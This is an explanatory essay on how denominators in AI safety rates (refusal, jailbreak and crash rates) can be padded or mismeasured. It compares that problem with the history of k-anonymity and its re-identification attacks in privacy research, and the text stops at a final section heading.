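# Padded and mismeasured denominators in AI safety metrics, and what failed privacy metrics show about them

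## How a reported safety rate is built and how its denominator misleads

AI safety metrics describe how often an AI system behaves acceptably or dangerously. Developers publish them when they release a model, researchers use them to compare models, and regulators have begun to treat them as evidence. Most are fractions, such as the share of harmful requests that a chatbot refused, the share of attacks that it resisted, or the share of its activity that someone monitored. The denominator is the total number of cases, such as prompts tested or miles driven. A rate can look strong because its denominator includes many cases that could never have gone wrong or counts the wrong thing.

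In privacy research, a data release could satisfy k-anonymity, a rule about how many records must look alike, and still expose the people in it. AI researchers now disagree about whether safety rates have a similar weakness, and whether to fix it with better measurement or a stricter kind of definition.

### The parts of a rate

Suppose a tester sends a model 1,000 prompts (the text that a user gives the model) and the model behaves acceptably on 950 of them. The numerator is 950, the denominator is 1,000, and the pass rate is 95%. That rate also depends on a sampling rule, which determines which prompts enter the test, and a scoring rule, which determines which answers count as acceptable.

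The result therefore depends on more than the model. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) lists the other factors as the procedure for provoking harmful answers, the scoring rule, the sampling, and the threat model, which is a statement of what an adversary wants, knows and can do. Changing any of these changes the result, even if the model stays the same.

The scoring rule can greatly change the reported safety rate. Many benchmarks (standard sets of test cases with a scoring method) use a second language model as the judge. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected six models' answers to the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a widely used benchmark. One judge model then graded them under twelve sets of instructions that were worded differently but shared the same definition of harm. For DeepSeek V3,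 the share of answers graded harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the wording, while for GPT-4.1 it varied by only 2.1 percentage points. Requests involving copyright were by far the most sensitive to wording, and the harassment figures did not change. Zhang had no human labels to show which wording was right, so the experiment shows that the rate is underspecified but not what the true rate is.

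### Padded and mismeasured denominators

If a model fails on 50 of the 10,000 prompts in a test, its pass rate is 99.5%. But suppose 9,000 of those prompts were harmless, such as requests for recipes, and no likely answer to them would have counted as a failure. All 50 failures then came from the other 1,000 prompts, where the pass rate was 95%. The model's failure rate on prompts that gave it a real chance to fail was therefore 5%, ten times the 0.5% calculated over the whole test.

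This denominator is padded, meaning that it includes cases that add no real test or protection. With enough padding, a tester could bring the reported rate as close to 100% as they like. Adding another 90,000 recipe requests, for example, could raise it to 99.95%. Padding doesn't change the ranking of two models that take the same test, because both failure counts are divided by the same number, but it does make rates from different tests impossible to compare.

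The 9,000 harmless prompts are padding if the claim is that the model resists harmful requests. But they belong in the count if the claim is about how often ordinary users will receive a bad answer, and nine in ten of those users' requests are harmless.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a document describing the model's testing and safeguards, reports both figures. On a set of deliberately difficult conversations involving sexual content, GPT-5.6 Sol avoided disallowed output 94.8% of the time, a failure rate of 5.2%. For ordinary ChatGPT traffic, OpenAI forecast that about 0.07% of the model's responses would break the same category of rules. The first failure rate is more than seventy times the second, though both describe the same model without its external safeguards. OpenAI built the difficult set around cases that its existing models had handled badly, and it warns that error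 rates there do not represent average traffic. A company that published only the forecast would have reported a pass rate of 99.93%, which is accurate for ordinary use but close to useless for judging how the model handles difficult conversations.

Padding can also build up without anyone adding to the test. As models improve, they become unlikely to fail on prompts that some earlier models failed, even though those prompts are as harmful as before. In its system card for GPT-5, OpenAI described its standard test for disallowed content as relatively saturated, with recent models performing close to perfectly and the test no longer giving a useful signal of incremental change.

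Other prompts reveal little about a model's safety. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) examined the prompt sets that researchers use to measure jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's training to refuse. One set included the question "Do I have cancer based on these symptoms?" with no symptoms given. Another asked for classified information about nuclear weapons, which a model presumably does not have. A model cannot give real help with either, so under a strict scoring rule it passes both regardless of its safeguards. A third set asked for ideas for using marijuana edibles, which are legal in many places, and GPT-4 readily answered. An attack can be counted as a success on that prompt without getting past any defence, which makes the model look less safe than it is.

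A denominator can also be mismeasured, meaning that the tester has miscounted the cases or counted something other than the opportunities for failure that the claim is about. Kaur found an example in Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2. The card reports that for four of 328 held-out prompts, or 1.2%, the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and 1.2% is the rate per prompt. Users receive responses, so the rate per response is more relevant to a claim about deployment, but it can't be calculated from the card. It could be lower than 1.2% if most flagged prompts produced one bad response out of five. The card does mention that about half of the sampled responses were affected in one of the four cases.

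A safety rate can also mislead when it weights every category of harm equally, even though people request some far more often than others. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) multiplied the share of requests that a model failed to refuse by how common such requests are in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Claude 3 Haiku refused similar shares of benchmark requests for sexual content (80.6%) and requests involving violence or extremism (84.8%), but sexual requests made up about 5.9% of the real queries and violent or extremist ones about 0.8%. Unrefused requests are therefore an estimated 1.15% of all queries for sexual content and 0.12% for violence or extremism, a roughly tenfold gap. These estimates are rough because WildChat has its own sampling bias, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge, and the multiplication assumes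 that benchmark requests are about as easy to refuse as real ones.

### What a test with no failures can support

Safety tests often end with no failures, but the true failure rate may still be above zero. Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate how high it could be. If n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the true failure rate is about 3/n.

If p is the true failure rate and the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one gives no information about the result of another, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The upper limit is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%, since a model with any higher failure rate would fail at least once in more than 95% of such tests. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the exact limit that *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives for small medical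 trials. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, this limit is close to 3/n when n is large.

So 300 clean trials support the claim that the failure rate is below 1%, but not that failures never happen. Drug-safety specialists apply the same rule when a suspected side effect fails to appear in a trial, and regulators require it, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also covers how thorough the methods for detecting the harm were, which matters just as much for AI. If a judge misses half of all harmful answers, the upper limit doubles to 2%.

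Kaur applied the rule to AI benchmarks. If a model had no failures on the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a popular set of harmful requests, the upper limit on its failure rate would be 0.57%. That is good evidence about a harm that occurs about one time in a hundred, but very weak evidence about rare harms. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts would still pass all 520 59% of the time, and one that fails once in 10,000 would do so 95% of the time. Supporting a claim of "below one in 10,000" takes about 30,000 independent prompts, and the largest of the eight test suites Kaur examined had 2,100.

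All of this assumes independence, and real test sets often violate it. Authors write a prompt and then reword it, or fill in a template many times over. If a model refuses one version it will probably refuse the others, so the later versions add little information. Survey statisticians handle this with an effective sample size, the number of independent cases that would carry as much information as the actual ones:

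effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the average number of prompts in a cluster and ρ (rho) is the correlation within clusters, which runs from 0 when the prompts behave independently to 1 when they always pass or fail together. For 300 prompts, consisting of 30 originals in ten wordings each, the formula gives:

| Correlation within clusters (ρ) | Effective number of prompts | Upper limit after zero failures |
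|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 158 | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 30 | 10% |

The last row is exact, because if ten wordings always give the same result, the tester has run 30 trials and recorded each result ten times. The two middle rows are approximations, because the formula corrects the variance of an average, and Kaur warns against treating its output as a true count of trials. Still, even a weak correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles the limit.

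Some published safety tests contain near-copies. Souly and colleagues counted 24 requests for bomb-making instructions among AdvBench's 520 prompts. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, reports checking its own 200 harm-related queries for overlapping text and finding 38 redundant ones. All 38 came from a single source of 66 questions about laboratory protocols, which reduced to 28 distinct groups, the largest containing twelve near-copies. That leaves 162 effective queries, so a confidence interval calculated from all 200 is too narrow by a factor of 1.11.

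These documented cases are much milder than the tenfold rewording in the table. Counting the 24 bomb requests in AdvBench as one raises the upper limit after a clean run only from about 0.58% to 0.60%. But a text comparison misses paraphrases that share few words with the original, so 162 is more likely to be too high than too low. Clustering is severe in some other benchmarks. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark about industrial maintenance, has about 45 question variants for each underlying rule, and these mostly succeed or fail together. Correcting for this reduces the effective sample to about 130 and widens the margin of error from 1.2 points to 7.5, which makes three leading models statistically indistinguishable. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such calculations, cites work by Miller in which the corrected standard errors were more than three times the naive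 ones. A standard error that is too small by a factor of three corresponds to a sample size overstated by a factor of nine.

### How common pass rates are

Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks, partly to learn how they measure risk and which risks they test. They searched preprints and the main machine-learning, language-processing and fairness conferences for papers whose titles or abstracts combined "benchmark" with terms such as "safety", "bias" or "red teaming", then filtered the results by hand. They coded the benchmarks in batches, stopped finding new patterns at about 160, and continued to 210 as a check. A second author cross-checked each coding assignment.

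Of the 210 benchmarks, 166 (79%) used a binary proportion as their main or only metric, classing each result as biased or unbiased, harmful or harmless, or a successful or failed attack. Only 36 distinguished between levels of severity, so in most of the others a mildly rude answer and a usable weapon recipe could each add one to the same count. The benchmarks also typically reported a single figure with no confidence interval. The reviewers did not draw a random sample, and they stopped when new patterns stopped appearing. They describe their counts as indicative trends, so 79% is not a precise estimate for the whole field, but the majority is large enough that the conclusion hardly depends on the exact figure.

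In a preliminary look at nine public disclosures about leading models, Kaur found only one binary harm rate for which the developer gave both an exact numerator and an exact denominator. None of the disclosures included the clustering information a reader would need to calculate an effective sample size.

### Averages and worst cases

Testers can repair many of these faults by removing prompts that cannot produce a failure, merging duplicates, counting responses when the claim is about responses, and publishing an upper limit. The result is a better average-case metric, meaning a figure that averages over a sample of cases, people or inputs.

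An average safety rate from a test applies to real use only if the test prompts resemble real ones. Kaur points out that a clean result on one distribution of prompts places no upper limit on harm under another, unless some assumption links the two. The failures may all come from kinds of prompts that users send constantly but the test almost never includes. When Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries, the benchmark prompts were about three times as similar to one another as they were to the queries. The comparison covers only ordinary use, and the benchmarks may be much closer to what real attackers send. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this.

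The linking assumption is harder to defend when there is an attacker, who will look for the region that the test missed. A worst-case definition deals with this by replacing the average with a safety property that must hold for every case and every adversary in a class. The threat model defines that class, for example as anyone who can send the model up to 100 messages but cannot alter its internal workings. A single counterexample refutes the property, but passing a finite number of tests cannot prove it unless they cover every case and adversary in the class, so its defenders need a proof or some other argument about how the system works.

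OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports refusal rates on a fixed set of attacks, with 95% confidence intervals, and a "worst-case" success rate against attackers that adapt over a conversation. The model passes the second measure, for a given number of attempts, only if it avoids unsafe help in all of them. This scoring rule is much stricter, but the result is still a rate over the attackers that OpenAI chose to run. The intervals on the fixed set likewise cover sampling error within that kind of attack, not attacks that nobody has tried. OpenAI similarly cautions that the absence of observed failures in its separate alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

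A well-measured average failure rate tells an ordinary user the chance of a bad answer. Someone responsible for keeping weapon designs from a determined attacker needs to know whether that attacker can succeed, and testing 30,000 more prompts of the same kind may not help. When is it enough to measure the rate better, and when must the metric be redefined?

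## How privacy metrics based on group size failed

Privacy researchers have faced a version of this choice since the late 1990s. Hospitals, schools and companies often share records about people for others to study, usually after removing the names. To judge whether a release was safe, researchers began to count how many of its records looked alike. The count was easy to understand and check, and organisations still use it widely. But other researchers soon found ways to learn people's secrets from releases that passed this test, and each revised metric was vulnerable to another attack.

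### Linking medical records to a voter list

The Group Insurance Commission, which bought health insurance for Massachusetts state employees, held medical records on about 135,000 employees and their relatives. It believed the records were anonymous, so it gave a copy to researchers and sold a copy to industry. In 1997 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney showed how to trace the records back to individuals. She paid twenty dollars for the list of registered voters in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which included their names and addresses. Both the list and the medical records gave each person's ZIP code, birth date and sex. If only one voter and one patient had the same combination of these three, they were probably the same person.

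William Weld, then governor of Massachusetts, lived in Cambridge, and his medical records were in the data. *k-anonymity* (Sweeney, 2002) reports that six people on the voter list had his birth date. Three of them were men, and Weld was the only one of the three who lived in his ZIP code. Sweeney had used a linkage attack, which identifies someone by joining a released dataset with other data.

One critic later disputed how typical Weld's case was, as Powar and Beresford recount in *SoK*. However, *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) used 1990 census figures to estimate that ZIP code, sex and full birth date singled out 216 million of 248 million Americans, or 87%. The share is so high because there are many more possible combinations than people. In Cambridge, two sexes, five ZIP codes and a hundred years of birth dates gave 365,000 possible combinations for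 54,805 voters, or almost seven per voter, so most voters probably had a combination no one else shared.

The 87% figure may be too high. *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* (Golle, 2006) repeated the calculation and got 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000. Golle could not explain the gap without more detail about Sweeney's method, but suspected that it arose partly because the complete 1990 census data was not available by ZIP code. Even on the lower estimate, the three fields identify well over half the population. The precise birth date matters most, because Golle's figure drops to 0.2% with only the year of birth.

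None of the three fields names anyone. Researchers call attributes like these quasi-identifiers, because they can single a person out in combination.

### Counting the records that match

If people are at risk because their combination of attributes is unique, an obvious defence is to make sure that no combination is unique. Samarati and Sweeney proposed a rule called k-anonymity, which requires each record in a release to share its combination of quasi-identifier values with at least k − 1 other records in that release.

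Publishers usually achieve this through generalisation, which means replacing exact values with vaguer ones, and by deleting values that are too distinctive. Machanavajjhala, Kifer and colleagues, in *ℓ-Diversity*, give an example with twelve patients at an imaginary hospital. In the original table, no two patients have the same ZIP code, age and nationality. The hospital hides the last digits of the ZIP codes, groups the ages and removes nationality, which leaves three groups of four:

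| Patients | ZIP code | Age | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 130xx | Under 30 | Heart disease (2), viral infection (2) |
| 5–8 | 1485x | 40 or over | Cancer (1), heart disease (1), viral infection (2) |
| 9–12 | 130xx | 30 to 39 | Cancer (4) |

This table is 4-anonymous. Someone who knows a patient's exact age, ZIP code and nationality can narrow the search to four records but no further. If they pick one of the four at random, they have a one in four chance of being right. This is probably why people often say that k-anonymity limits the chance of re-identification to 1/k. The essay *Why the k in k-anonymity does not reflect any re-identification probability* disputes that claim.

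The rule depends on Sweeney's stated assumption that the publisher knows which attributes to treat as quasi-identifiers. She acknowledged that a publisher cannot always know what each recipient knows, and that a mistake would leave people easier to identify than intended. She recommended contracts and policies as further protection, and said the aim was primarily to protect against known attacks.

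### A group of k with one diagnosis

The table has a more basic problem, even if the hospital chose its quasi-identifiers correctly. Suppose that Alice knows her neighbour Bob is in it. Bob is a 31-year-old American who lives in ZIP code 13053, so his record is one of the last four. Alice can't tell which one is his, but all four patients have cancer, so she learns his diagnosis even though the table satisfies 4-anonymity.

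Machanavajjhala and colleagues estimate how often this would happen by chance. In their example, 60,000 records are divided into 12,000 groups of five, and the sensitive attribute has three equally likely values and is unrelated to the quasi-identifiers. The chance that all five people in a group have the same value is 3 × (1/3)^5, or 1 in 81. This would happen in about 148 groups, exposing about 740 people.

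A larger k helps a great deal under these assumptions. With groups of ten, the same calculation gives an expected total of about three people. But illness depends on age and place, so a shared diagnosis often isn't a coincidence. Fifty people in their nineties from the same care home might all have dementia, and a publisher could still report k = 50 for them.

Outside knowledge can have the same effect even when the diagnoses differ. Machanavajjhala and colleagues describe a 21-year-old Japanese patient, Umeko, whose record is among the first four. Two of those patients have heart disease and two have a viral infection. An acquaintance who knows that heart disease is very rare among Japanese people can be nearly certain that Umeko has the infection. Her group still has four records, but only two could plausibly be hers, and both have the same diagnosis.

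### Repairing the count with l-diversity and t-closeness

Machanavajjhala and colleagues proposed l-diversity, which also requires each group to contain at least l "well-represented" sensitive values. That phrase can be defined in several ways. *Short Summary of Syntactic Privacy* (Zapatka, Stock and colleagues, 2023) gives the simplest version, in which no value may account for more than 1/l of the records in a group. The first two groups in the hospital's table pass with l = 2, because no condition affects more than half of the patients in either group. Bob's group fails, so the hospital would have to merge it with another group or hide more information.

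Under this rule, an attacker has to rule out at least l − 1 possible values to be certain of someone's secret, so attacks based on outside knowledge get harder as l increases. Umeko's group is 2-diverse, so her acquaintance needed to rule out only one condition.

The l-diversity rule also treats any two different values as equally different. A group containing lung cancer, bowel cancer and skin cancer in equal numbers would be 3-diverse, yet anyone who found Bob's group would learn that he has cancer. The rule also allows an attacker to learn that someone is more likely to have a disease. Zapatka and colleagues describe a table in which one patient in nine has a fatal disease, but one in three has it within a particular group. If an attacker places someone in that group, the estimated chance that this person has the disease triples. The person has lost some privacy, even though the attacker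 isn't certain of the diagnosis.

The next repair, t-closeness, limits how far each group's mix of sensitive values may differ from the mix in the whole table. It measures this difference with the Earth Mover's Distance, which is roughly the amount of probability that must be moved to turn one distribution into the other, multiplied by how far it moves. If the only outcomes are having the fatal disease or not, and the distance between them is 1, a change from one in nine to one in three gives a difference of 2/9, or about 0.22. A publisher that had set t at 0.1 would have to regroup the records.

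The distance measures absolute changes, so a rise from 1% to 11% counts the same as a rise from 50% to 60%. But the first makes a diagnosis eleven times as likely, which may matter much more to someone with a rare condition. Zapatka and colleagues explain this problem, citing Cao and Karras, who proposed another definition, β-likeness, that limits the relative change.

Setting t to zero would solve both problems. Every group would have the same mix of diagnoses as the whole table, so nobody could learn anything about Bob's illness from his age and ZIP code. But a medical researcher couldn't use the table to study how illness varies with age or place, which may be the reason for publishing it.

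### Two safe releases that are unsafe together

All three rules apply to one release at a time. *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* (Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) showed what can happen when two organisations publish data about some of the same people.

Suppose two hospitals in a city each release patient records. The first release is 4-anonymous and the second is 6-anonymous. An employer knows that a 28-year-old employee recently visited both hospitals, and knows her ZIP code. In the first release she could be any of four patients, who between them have AIDS, heart disease and viral infections. In the second she could be any of six, who have AIDS, tuberculosis, flu and cancer. AIDS is the only condition on both lists, so if she went to both hospitals for the same illness, the employer can tell that she has AIDS.

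Ganta and colleagues tested this attack on two datasets of American census records. From each dataset they drew two samples that had 5,000 people in common, anonymised the samples separately, and treated occupation as the secret. With k = 5 in both samples, the attack revealed the exact occupation of about 12% of the shared people in the first dataset and about 60% in the second. It narrowed the possible occupations to four or fewer for more than 60% of the shared people in the first dataset and about 95% in the second.

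The gap between the datasets probably comes mostly from the number of possible occupations, which was 14 in the first and 247 in the second. With only 14, a large group could contain nearly all of them, and two groups would have many in common. The second dataset's groups were also much bigger than the rule required, averaging nearly 40 records, and the attack still exposed most of the people in both samples. Larger values of k did reduce the number of people exposed.

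These figures assume an attacker who knows that the target is in both releases and can always find the right group. Finding the group is trivial for some anonymisation methods. For one method that replaces each person's values with a group average, choosing the closest average found the right group about 70% of the time, so a real attacker would do somewhat worse than in the experiment.

The repairs to k-anonymity did not prevent the attack. Two groups can each contain many occupations but share only one, so l-diversity in each release does not guarantee diversity in the overlap. t-closeness had a similar problem. Both repairs reduced the number of people exposed, but they required much larger groups, which removed a lot of detail from the data. In the larger dataset, groups averaged 45 records under k-anonymity with k = 10. Adding l-diversity with l = 5 raised the average to about 450, and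 adding t-closeness with t = 0.4 instead raised it to nearly 1,300.

Ganta and colleagues do not regard this as a flaw in the schemes, because nobody designed them for independent releases. But a hospital can't avoid the situation. Sweeney had already recognised that successive releases could be linked, and argued that a publisher should treat every attribute in its earlier releases as a quasi-identifier in later ones. This works, with some loss of detail, when one organisation controls all the releases, but a hospital can't apply it to data that another hospital will publish next year. k-anonymity provides no general guarantee under composition, which means combining several outputs that each satisfy the guarantee on their own.

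### AOL and Netflix

k-anonymity also assumes that a publisher can separate the attributes that might identify people from the ones that need protecting. That is plausible for a hospital table with a column for age and a column for diagnosis, but much less so for records of what people do online.

In 2006 AOL released supposedly anonymous records of its users' web searches. *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) lists the resulting privacy breaches among the most famous cases of re-identification. A query about a local school could help identify someone, a query about symptoms could be what they want to hide, and many queries could both identify someone and reveal something private. The publisher can't tell in advance which queries an attacker will already know about.

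Netflix released a dataset with the same problem two months later. It was offering a million dollars for a better way to recommend films, and gave contestants about 100 million dated ratings by 480,189 subscribers, without names. Netflix said that even someone who knew all their own ratings and dates probably couldn't identify them reliably in the data, because it had included only a small sample of its subscribers and altered some ratings.

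Narayanan and Shmatikov tested this claim by assuming an attacker who knows roughly how and when a subscriber rated a few films. Their program scores every record by how well it matches this knowledge. Matches on obscure films count for more, because fewer people have rated them. The program reports a match only if the best score is well above the second best. This requirement lets it tolerate errors in the attacker's knowledge, and usually keeps it from picking the wrong record when the target isn't in the released sample.

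With eight ratings, two of which could be completely wrong, and dates accurate to within 14 days, the attacker could single out 99% of the records. Two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough for 68%, and they still narrowed the search for the other 32%. An attacker who knew nothing about the target started with about 19 bits of uncertainty, where removing one bit halves the number of equally likely candidates. Two ratings reduced this to around 3 bits, equivalent to eight equally likely records. Even without dates, an attacker who knew six out of eight films from outside the 500 most-rated could identify 84% of subscribers.

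Adding more people to such a dataset gives each of them little extra protection. A simplified version of Narayanan and Shmatikov's proof shows why. Suppose every other subscriber agrees with the target on less than half of the target's ratings. If the attacker knows m of those ratings, chosen at random, the chance that a particular subscriber matches all of them is below (1/2)^m. With N subscribers, the chance of any false match is therefore below N × (1/2)^m. For the Netflix data, 26 known ratings would bring this below 1%. If Netflix had released twice as many subscribers' records, the attacker would have needed 27. This bound overstates what an attacker needs in practice. Far fewer ratings were enough in the experiments, because people's viewing histories differ so much. For most subscribers, no one else in the dataset had even a moderately similar list of films.

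Narayanan and Shmatikov also tried a real linkage attack, using public ratings from the Internet Movie Database (IMDb). To comply with the site's terms, they examined only a few dozen IMDb users, and they found strong matches for two. The best-matching record scored 28 standard deviations above the second-best for one user and 15 above it for the other. From one of these records they could infer the person's likely political and religious views, which the public ratings hadn't revealed. They couldn't confirm the identifications, and two matches are too few to show what share of subscribers a similar attack would find.

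The study shows how little k-anonymity could have helped Netflix. Any two subscribers have so little in common that a publisher would have to remove nearly everything from their records to make them match, which would have left the contestants almost nothing to learn from. The study isn't an example of k-anonymity failing after someone applied it, because Netflix had not made its data k-anonymous for any k above 1.

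### Recovering hidden values without any outside data

*Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses* (Cohen, 2022) showed that k-anonymity can fail even when a cautious publisher treats every attribute as a quasi-identifier, and that the attacker may not need a second dataset. Without this result, defenders of k-anonymity could still blame the earlier failures on poor judgement about what an attacker might know. When every attribute is a quasi-identifier, l-diversity and t-closeness reduce to k-anonymity, since there is no separate sensitive attribute left to protect.

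The attack exploits the publisher's effort to keep the data useful. Most software generalises values according to a fixed hierarchy, such as city, country and continent. Cohen considers software that is also minimal, meaning it never makes a value vaguer than necessary. Suppose a table records people as young, middle-aged or old, and two men in a 2-anonymous release both appear as "not young". If both were old, they would already have matched and the software would have published "old", and likewise if both were middle-aged. So the release reveals that one is middle-aged and the other old, which the generalisation was meant to hide.

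Cohen turned this observation into an attack called downcoding, which recovers more specific values from the published ones. One example has 100 records in ten clusters, with k = 10. Most records in a cluster are close to its centre on every attribute, but about one in ten is an outlier that is near the centre on only about half of them. If a cluster has nine ordinary records and one outlier, all ten must look the same after anonymisation, so the software publishes a narrow range for each attribute where the outlier is near the centre and a wide range for each attribute where it isn't. An attacker who sees a wide range can infer that the outlier was far from the centre on that attribute and that the other nine people weren't. With enough attributes, the pattern of wide and narrow ranges probably fits nobody else in the population.

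Cohen proved that for every k, there are datasets and hierarchies on which all minimal, hierarchical software is vulnerable. In one version of the proof, the attacker recovers hidden information about at least three eighths of the attributes for a fixed share of the records, and almost always succeeds when the dataset is large. In another version, which uses a more artificial dataset, the attacker recovers every attribute of every record with probability arbitrarily close to 1.

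Cohen constructed the theorem's data distributions and hierarchies to make the proof work, and the attacker knows both. Cohen left tests on real anonymisation software for future work, and was not aware of any free package that guarantees minimality. A hospital therefore can't use the theorem to estimate how likely an attack on its own data is. But the theorem means that k-anonymity alone can't guarantee protection, even with every attribute included, because any protection also depends on assumptions about the data that aren't part of the definition.

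Cohen's other attack was on a real release, and did use outside data. Harvard and MIT had published records of 476,532 students on their online learning platform, EdX. Experts had made the data 5-anonymous to comply with a federal privacy law, but they applied the rule separately to 17 overlapping sets of attributes. One set combined a student's sex, birth year and country with enrolment and forum posts in a single course. When Cohen combined all the sets, 33,925 students, or 7.1%, were unique. Many students had left out personal details, which makes some of these apparent matches ambiguous, but 9,125 were unique even after allowing for that. The rule failed within a single release for much the same reason as it did across two hospitals.

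People often list completed courses on LinkedIn. Cohen searched there for 135 EdX students and identified three, with an estimated 90–95% confidence in each match. The university's ethics board had ruled out contacting them to check. All three had failed to complete another course, which their LinkedIn profiles didn't mention. These matches are enough to show that a release prepared by experts under a privacy law could expose real people. The rate of three in 135 isn't an estimate of the risk to students in general, because Cohen had picked students with especially distinctive records, and the search depended on who had a profile that Cohen could find.

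### Whether to count the dataset or the population

The count has mostly been too generous so far, but it can also be too strict, because k-anonymity compares each record only with others in the same release. Ted's *k-map, the weird cousin of k-anonymity* gives the example of a doctor who wants to share data from a study of about 40 people. One participant is 79 and lives in ZIP code 85535, which covers Eden, Arizona. Another is 42 and lives in 60629, part of Chicago. Each may be the only participant with that age and ZIP code, so k-anonymity gives both the same score, k = 1.

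But about 20 people live in the Arizona ZIP code, and probably only one of them is 79. More than 100,000 live in the Chicago one, including perhaps a thousand who are 42. Someone trying to identify the participants from the study data could easily identify the first but would have little hope with the second. For this attacker, the relevant denominator is the number of matching people in the population, so k-anonymity's denominator is mismeasured.

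A definition called k-map instead requires each combination of quasi-identifiers in the release to match at least k people in a larger dataset that an attacker might search, such as a register of everyone in the country. In the doctor's data, only the first record needs to change. Publishing its ZIP code as 85xxx widens the area to include Phoenix and probably more than a thousand people of the same age. The data would then satisfy k-map with k = 1,000, while k-anonymity would still give k = 1.

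The larger number is only meaningful if the attacker doesn't know who took part in the study. A colleague who knows that a certain 42-year-old from that part of Chicago took part can identify the only matching record, and the thousand other residents offer no protection. Neither denominator is correct for every attacker, so a publisher has to decide on a threat model before choosing a denominator.

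Publishers usually can't calculate k-map because they would need the same population data as the attacker. They may not be legally allowed to obtain voter lists, and commercial databases are expensive. Sweeney, who also introduced k-map, gave a similar reason for preferring k-anonymity, which a publisher could enforce on the released data. This made k-anonymity practical, but it meant that publishers counted the records they had instead of the population data an attacker would search.

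An attacker can also pad a count within the dataset. The PhD thesis *Lowering the cost of anonymization* notes that an attacker who can add records may create enough fake ones to push a particular combination over the threshold. If an online service publishes details only for groups of at least ten users, someone could open nine accounts that match a target's profile, and the group would reach ten with only one real person in it. The thesis describes this attack as unlikely for medical data but realistic for online services, where fake accounts are easy to create.

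### What k measures

K-anonymity limits the chance of re-identification to 1/k only if all k candidates are equally likely, and they rarely are. Suppose an attacker has ten candidates, but other information makes one 91% likely and each of the others 1% likely. The attacker is left with about 0.7 bits of uncertainty, less than in a fair coin toss, whereas ten equally likely candidates would leave about 3.3 bits. Narayanan and Shmatikov rejected the number of candidates as a metric for this reason and measured the attacker's remaining uncertainty in bits.

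Any rule that checks only the published data also fails to account for what the choice of data reveals. *Lowering the cost of anonymization* describes a publisher with three datasets that all satisfy the chosen definition. The publisher releases the first if a woman called Camille is in the original data and has HIV, the second if she is in it but doesn't, and the third if she isn't in it. Anyone who knows this procedure learns Camille's status from which dataset appears. Nobody would really anonymise data this way, but Cohen's attack on minimal software works on the same principle, because the software's choice between acceptable outputs depends on the values it is hiding. This was one of the insights behind differential privacy, which applies to the process that produces the release and limits how much any one person's data can change the probability of any output.

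k is the number of released records that match on the attributes that the publisher chose to compare. An adversary's uncertainty depends on how likely each possible secret is, given everything the adversary knows about the person, about other releases and about how the publisher prepared the data. A group of k records leaves the adversary with k equally likely answers only if every record is equally likely to be the right one, no two contain the same secret, and the adversary has no other information that would rule any of them out.

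## The case for rates measured on representative use

One proposed fix for a bad denominator is to count failures per real opportunity to fail, such as crashes per mile driven or harmful answers per user request, and to draw test cases from actual use. The main argument for this is that ordinary use can cause more harm than attacks, because people who aren't trying to make a chatbot or driverless car fail far outnumber those who are. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in one of every 10,000 health conversations. If people have 100 million of those conversations a month, it will give dangerous advice 10,000 times. A thousand attackers who each succeeded twice would get only 2,000 harmful answers.

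Whether most harm comes from ordinary use also depends on how bad each failure is. The claim is hard to dispute for road crashes but much less certain for language models, because one attacker with a working weapon design could do more damage than all of the bad advice combined. Still, a rate measured on real use is also useful as a forecast that a developer can compare with what happens after release, whereas a pass rate on deliberately difficult prompts doesn't predict any observable number.

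### Crashes per mile

Automated driving is the best-developed example. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), requires companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving or driver assistance. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), cars with driver-assistance systems had more than 2,400 reported crashes between July 2021 and November 2023, and fully automated cars had nearly 340. Tesla accounted for most of the driver-assistance reports, probably more because of the size of its fleet than because of its risk per mile. A company whose cars drive ten times as far has about ten times as many opportunities to crash.

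Exposure is the amount of activity in which a failure could have happened. Without it, a rising count of incidents involving autonomous vehicles could mean that the cars are getting more dangerous or just that there are more of them. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divided such incidents by the 23.4 million test miles that companies reported to California between December 2020 and November 2024. The rate averaged 1.67 incidents per million miles, with no significant trend.

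The crash rate depends heavily on the mileage, which companies know and outsiders often have to guess. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) estimated from published milestones that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven about 116 million miles without a driver in four cities over the period studied. With the same crash reports, the rate of reported crashes fell from 6.3 to 4.8 per million miles as the assumed mileage rose from 100 million to 130 million.

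The numerator has problems too. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that NHTSA's data can include unverified details and several reports of the same crash, and that companies differ in how much they can learn about their cars' crashes. A company with better sensors and data links may report more crashes simply because it learns of more.

### Matching roads and conditions

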